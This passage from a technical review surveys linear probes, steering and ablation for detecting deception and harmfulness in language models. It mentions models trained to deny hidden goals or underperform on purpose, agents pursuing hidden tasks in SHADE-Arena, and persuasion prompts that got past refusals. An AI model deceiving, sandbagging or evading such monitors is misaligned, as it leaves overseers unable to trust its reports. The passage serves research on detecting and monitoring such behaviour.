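If no single probe works everywhere, one option is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tests this by changing only the instructions in Apollo's recipe. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, along with control pairs and other ways of phrasing the honest–dishonest contrast. All the probes are logistic regressions.

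Choosing the probe with the best average on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came from a prompt about lying under pressure. Reversing the sign of the original probe would alone have given 0.626 on the same dataset.

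Two checks suggest that the gain isn't all due to selection. When the data were split in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the Apollo baseline in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked in the top three in 8 cases, compared with three expected by chance. Knowing the kind of lie in advance therefore helps, though not reliably.

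Matched probes also fell far short of the best possible result. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained the information, but training on the instructed lies didn't find the right direction.

The same paper trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token rules. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each setting varied. The Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and its validation examples came from three datasets, so it wouldn't have revealed a reversal like the one in Liars' Bench.

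### Directions from role-played characters

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to avoid the quirks of any one deception dataset by having Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist and a whistleblower. Every character answered the same ten questions, and averaging the activations over each character's answers gave one vector per character. The first principal component of these vectors cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.

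They then projected five deception datasets onto the first three components and trained logistic probes on the three scores. These probes usually transferred better to other datasets than probes trained on the full activations, especially where the full-activation probes had done badly, but they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The same procedure improved transfer between sycophancy datasets, which fell into two groups with little transfer between them.

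Al Zami and colleagues repeated the method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where it gave mixed results. They trained on one of six datasets at a time, tested on the other five and averaged the AUROCs:

| Probe or direction | Average AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|
| Probe on full activations | 0.732 |
| Probe on three persona components | 0.639 |
| Difference in means between deceptive and honest characters | 0.832 |
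| Probe on three components, with more characters | 0.866 |
| Difference in means, with more characters | 0.916 |

Principal components hurt transfer with the original characters and helped with the larger set. The difference in means did better in both cases. It also uses no lies from the test datasets and has nothing to tune except a sign.

There is reason for some caution about the 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues designed the extra characters after seeing the original direction fail on the knowledge report dataset, and the improvement on that dataset mostly reflects wording. A direction built only from the new characters flagged 88% of the lies in it, but also 95% of the honest denials. In a preregistered test, adding random characters often improved the direction as much as the designed ones did (p = 0.165). On Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the direction with more characters did worse than an ordinary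 probe, averaging 0.453 against 0.559.

Its advantage also disappeared on other data. On a separate set of Llama's own lies, it scored 0.977, and an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.971. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, the ordinary probe scored higher, 0.784 to 0.705.

### Richer probes and broader data

A linear probe may miss a signal that depends on combinations of features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested this on Mistral Small 3.1 24B by training several kinds of probe on 1,000 replies from DolusChat and testing them on four Liars' Bench datasets at two depths in the model. Averaged over the eight tests, logistic regression scored 0.47, difference in means 0.41 and a probe with quadratic terms 0.42. A probe on a two-dimensional subspace for truth and negation scored highest, at 0.48. Probes trained on the test datasets averaged 0.93.

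Scores depended far more on the test dataset than on the method. At the deeper layer, the same logistic probe scored 0.84 on the convincing game and 0.13 on the knowledge report. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data did not give the best result on any dataset, so variety alone isn't enough. All three types come from DolusChat, so the mixture may not have varied the features that mattered.

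*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used a much more varied dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from short conversations to long agent sessions. About three quarters end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. The original answer and the reply can each be honest or dishonest, so a probe can't learn to treat admitting a lie as lying.

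They trained four kinds of probe: an average of linear probes from several layers, an average of small neural networks, a probe that uses covariances across tokens, and a small transformer that reads all the chosen tokens and layers. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task and sometimes also a hidden one. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared each probe's scores for a "yes" and a "no" answer.

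On the three largest models, performance kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. The four probes scored within 0.05 of one another on the larger models, except on Kimi K3, where the two richest probes scored 0.98, the neural networks 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. The best result on SHADE-Arena was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

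The probes also worked on most of the models trained to lie that earlier detectors had failed on. The test covered seven models from Cooney and colleagues and one new one, and compared false denials of a model's hidden goal with true denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight and 0.63 for the worst, a model trained to underperform at maths. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the transformer probe. The follow-up question may therefore explain much of the probes' success, since it turns many kinds of deception into the same kind of false answer.

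### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem, though there is less evidence for it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that such probes performed poorly on data from other sources. Classifiers that only count short word sequences did about as well as the probes, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence that they detect harmfulness in the activations.

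Wang and colleagues then rewrote datasets to remove the harmful meaning and traced the probes' decisions to the phrasing of instructions and the presence of trigger words. A probe that relies on trigger words could flag a harmless question like "How do I kill a Python process?" and miss a harmful request written in polite, technical language. Reliance on these features could also explain why Shah and colleagues' harm probes lost accuracy on other datasets.

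Topic and wording require different tests. Training a probe on fraud and testing it on weapons shows whether it carries over to a new topic, but it may do so by detecting a style that both sets of harmful requests share. Testing whether the probe relies on wording requires harmless requests with the same trigger words and sentence patterns, and harmful requests without them.

### A missing direction or the wrong training data

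Joint training can succeed even if a model has no single shared representation of lying. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each of ten kinds of lie, and each direction responds only to its own kind. The sum of the ten would detect every kind, although the model represents nothing they have in common. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility as one reason why steering with the general direction works badly.

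A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of training. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five of their six datasets and tested them on the sixth, the average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Without the knowledge report, the averages were 0.915 and 0.758. Training on more kinds of lie wouldn't have helped if each kind had its own direction that carried no information about the others, so the kinds must share something. That might still be a confound, such as obedience to an instruction to lie.

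von Klinski and colleagues tested this confound. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half as an ordinary assistant and half as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the harder version of the test, they put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. The false answer then follows the prompt and the true one goes against it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on this test and on their bracket questions, where only the false answer obeys the formatting rule:

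| Training data | Method | Same character prompt | Bracket questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no pair about being a helpful AI | Difference | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Instructed pairs, Apollo version | Logistic | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Instructed pairs, Zou and colleagues' version | PCA | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| DolusChat, 129,776 replies | Logistic | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | Logistic | 0.89 | 0.11 |
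| The same, plus answers to instructions to be wrong | Logistic | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last two rows use the same method and largely the same statements. The main difference is the added examples, in which obeying the prompt means giving a false answer. They raised the score on the bracket questions from 0.11 to 1.00, as expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed them to break the link between truth and obedience. The new probe also did best on the character test, which uses quite different prompts and questions.

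This supports the second explanation, that a more general direction exists and ordinary training data don't isolate it. But how general a direction is depends on what counts as a lie. If a prompt asks for falsehoods, von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer as honest, while Ying and colleagues label it as a lie. Each group found a direction that fits its own labels, and no single direction can fit both sets. Researchers have to choose a definition of lying before collecting data, because no fitting method can determine which definition is right.

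Most of the evidence suggests that the choice of training data matters more than the method. The probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* differed by at most 0.07 on average when trained on the same data, and those of Hollinsworth and colleagues usually differed by less than 0.05. Adding suitable examples or more kinds of lies to the training data often changed the results by 0.1 or more.

The main exception is the gap on the character test between PCA (0.82) and logistic regression (0.44), both trained on instructed pairs. The two training sets are nearly identical, but the instructions differ by a word and the probes may use different layers. In Liars' Bench, changing the layer alone had an even larger effect. A fair comparison would fit both methods to the same activations at every layer, choose the layer without using the test data, and then evaluate both on the character test.

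## Steering and ablation as tests of a direction

A direction can pass every held-out test without affecting the model's output. Activations contain information that later layers may never use, and a probe can rely on any information that predicts the label. Researchers therefore test a direction by changing the activations along it and observing the output. Steering adds the direction to test whether it can produce the behaviour, and ablation removes it to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

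### Why prediction and effect come apart

Suppose a later part of the model responds to the activations x through vᵀx, where v is a vector. Adding αw to the activations changes vᵀx by αvᵀw. How well w predicts the label depends on how the examples scatter along w, not on v.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the LDA direction (1, 8) detects deception better than Δμ = (2, 1). Which direction has the larger effect in steering depends on which coordinate later layers use, and we can't determine that from the labelled activations. If they use only the first coordinate, a push of length 1 along Δμ changes their response by 0.89, while the same push along the LDA direction changes it by 0.12. If they use only the second coordinate, the LDA direction has the larger effect, 0.99 against 0.45.

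In practice the first case seems more common. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering at ten depths in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that steered best were at least as close to Δμ as those that detected best. An intermediate direction initially steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than Δμ, but when they used matching texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

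Galeone and colleagues report a more extreme case. Across four models, the direction that perfectly detects invented entities has a cosine of only 0.12–0.20 with the direction that makes the model refuse, and the refusal direction is a weak detector. The detection direction fails to cause refusal, they argue, because a mechanism copies the entity's name into the output and overwhelms the signal that the entity is unknown. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one measure of refusal from 13% to 60%.

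### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so a steering result needs a comparison with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from questions that a model could and couldn't answer, then steered towards it on obscure factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in three models. Random directions raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

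The same steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers on questions the model sometimes answered correctly. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections don't show that steering recovered hidden knowledge. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the right and wrong answers were almost equally likely, and that a small shift in almost any direction could change which one the model gave.

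The usual control is a random direction of the same length, but pushes of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at strengths that have equal side effects, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

In an ablation test, the random directions used for comparison need to match the concept direction in variance. Projecting out a random direction removes about 1/p of the total variance on average, and a concept direction may remove far more. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. The model lost at most 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy when these were removed, so the amount of variance removed didn't explain any larger loss from removing the probe direction.

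Standardising activations before fitting a probe can spoil an ablation in the opposite way, because it can turn the probe direction towards coordinates that barely vary. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which is almost no evidence about whether the model used the information the probe detected.

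Steered text also needs a quality check, because strong steering can produce text that mentions the concept but is otherwise useless. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a language model to give each output three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combine these with a harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. They choose the steering strength on half the instructions and report the score on the other half.

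Steered text can be fluent but factually wrong. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, steered a Llama model to take "Newton" to mean the American football player Cam Newton. The model described an NBA champion from the Los Angeles Lakers when steered with a PCA direction, and said Newton invented the first baseball when steered with a linear regression direction. These are selected examples, but they show why a judge should check facts as well as style.

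### Methods compared on both tasks

AxBench is the largest direct comparison of methods. It covers 500 concepts, with 72 positive and 72 negative training texts for each, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts come from descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labels and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. The test texts include hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. Average scores were:

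| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Autoencoder feature that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

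Difference in means and the probe are tied on detection, but difference in means steers more than twice as well. Detection and steering also differed for the autoencoder, where using labels to choose the feature that detects best raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write the positive examples. A single direction can therefore do both jobs fairly well if the fitting method takes the model's output into account, but none of this report's main candidates take it into account.

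The benchmark has two limitations. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so the detection task is easy and may not reveal differences that would matter for deception. Wu and colleagues also scale each push by the largest score along the direction in the detection data. Probe directions often run along axes with little variance, so this rule may have given the probe weaker pushes than difference in means. Still, Sadeghi and Becker found the same ordering for truthfulness with side effects held equal.

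In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge AxBench's conclusion about autoencoders. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, these features steered less well than prompting but about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than it did in AxBench, so the concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some outputs that were clearly about the right topic. Their results strengthen the case for autoencoders but don't change the ranking of difference in means and probes.

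Beaglehole and colleagues found a different ranking. Their paper, since retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, introduces a use of recursive feature machines (RFMs). An RFM fits a nonlinear predictor to the activations and then extracts the direction along which its predictions change most. For monitoring, they compared methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

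| Method | Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Toxic chats (ToxicChat) | Untruthful answers (TruthGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Linear regression | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| PCA of pair differences | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

No method performed best on all three datasets. F1 depends on the cut-off, so the gap between linear and logistic regression on AgentHarm may not reflect the quality of their directions. Combining all layers often helped more than changing the method. For example, it raised logistic regression's score on AgentHarm from 0.56 to 0.72. These monitoring tests don't include difference in means.

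When Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, RFMs and both kinds of regression beat difference in means, and PCA never produced a valid translation. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Beaglehole and colleagues added a vector at every layer. A regression direction can also lie near Δμ or far from it, depending on the regression's penalty. Difference in means is a sensible first choice for steering, but it isn't always the best one.

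### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions, each about a behaviour such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. The steering vector for each behaviour was the mean difference over 250 pairs. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

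Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well: the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean, and the gap between the classes along Δμ, in units of their standard deviation. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with high values. A low average cosine means that the pair differences point in many directions, so their mean represents few of them well.

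Even for behaviours that steered badly, LDA and logistic regression separated the two classes with little or no overlap. This separation could be due to chance, because Joschka Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, in 4,096 dimensions. It is therefore weak evidence that a concept can be readable without being steerable. The overlap along Δμ, the difference in means, is more informative because that method overfits less.

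Changing the prompts raised the agreement between pairs without improving steering. When the two members of each pair had opposite instructions, ten pairs were enough to determine the vector almost completely for most behaviours, probably because every difference contained the effect of the same instructions. Agreement between pairs can therefore help compare behaviours under one prompt format, but it's a poor criterion for choosing the format.

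### Refitting the probe after a removal

Researchers often project a probe's weight vector out of a model's activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. The size of the drop supposedly shows whether the model needed the information the probe detects. Jiang tested this reasoning on small models trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the product of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets.

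Removing the probe's direction reduced a transformer's above-chance accuracy on brackets by nearly a third, but models lost less than 5% on parity and permutations. When Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs, so the information was still there. This means neither result showed whether the model needed that information, though the usual conclusion would be that the bracket model needs the depth it represents and the others don't need what the probes found.

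Jiang explains this with an example in which a label y is stored in two coordinates, h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second. This removal makes the model's performance collapse if the model uses the first coordinate, but has no effect if it uses the second. Removing the difference in means, which lies along (1, 1), would erase both copies and leave (0, 0). So the failure comes partly from removing a filter instead of a pattern.

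Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until a new probe failed or the number of directions reached a limit. This reduced the models' above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The information that had seemed irrelevant was in a part of the activations that the models needed.

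The random subspaces are essential because removing many directions does damage whichever directions they are. On the bracket task, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer with 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size caused losses of 31–64%. The comparison was much clearer for the transformer with 32 directions, where removing INLP's directions caused a loss of 83%, against 4% for random ones.

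In one parity run, by contrast, a new probe was at chance after INLP had removed 23 directions, but the model performed as well as before. The model may have used a nonlinear form of the information or had another way to compute the answer. In larger pretrained models, the probe fell to chance before the limit in only 4 of 16 runs, so those results are incomplete. LEACE would be a useful alternative for yes-or-no labels such as parity.

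### Harmfulness or refusal

Researchers often look for harmfulness by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide. The resulting direction could track either concept or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by also including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these examples clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model refused. The choice of token alone can therefore determine which concept a direction captures.

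The four groups also show what the standard contrast measures. Let HR and HA be the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and answered, and SR and SA the same for harmless (safe) requests. Two balanced differences separate the concepts:

harmfulness = ½[(HR − SR) + (HA − SA)]

refusal = ½[(HR − HA) + (SR − SA)]

The two parts add up to exactly HR − SA, the standard contrast. Separating them requires labels for both harmfulness and the model's response, with examples in all four groups. The groups should also match in topic and wording, because harmful requests that a model answers may be milder or less direct than those it refuses.

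Simple steering can't distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question for the model to answer with "Certainly" or "No", asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

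They interpret the second result as a sign that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. A reader of their forum post pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, which complicates this interpretation. They replied that the direction may just promote words associated with refusal. "No" is such a word, so steering towards refusal would favour "No" whether or not the model's judgement had changed. Asking whether the request is safe would test this, because "No" would then mean that the request is harmful. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because that direction made the model stop answering "No".

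The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, so refusal may account for part of the direction shared by Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes. The distinction matters for monitoring because a model sometimes answers a request that its activations represent as harmful. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, a detector based on harmfulness was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

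### What a successful intervention proves

A well-controlled steering experiment shows that a push of a certain size at a certain layer changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the direction represents the concept it was named after. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found one direction for whether an argument is logically valid and another for whether a statement is true. Steering along either direction also changed the model's judgements about the other concept. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53–0.64, while the validity direction was nearly perpendicular to a harmlessness direction. Someone who had tested the truth direction only on validity could easily have called it a validity direction. A test of specificity therefore has to include related concepts that steering along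 the direction shouldn't affect.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is unique. Joschka Braun made seven steering vectors for each behaviour from different prompt formats. Their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average.

Steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, since it can create activations that ordinary text never produces. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a pathway that was otherwise dormant. Evidence of normal use has to come from ablation. A probe refitted after the ablation must perform at chance, and ablating random subspaces of the same size must cause a much smaller loss. Even then, the model may have needed something else in the ablated subspace, and the computation may happen at another layer.

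A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the strength or layer may be wrong or the model may hold a second copy of the information. On a parity task, replacing the whole activation at one position in one of Jiang's pretrained models with the activation from another input moved the output 97.5% of the way to that input's answer. Removing the probe's direction at any layer of the same model had no clear effect on this task.
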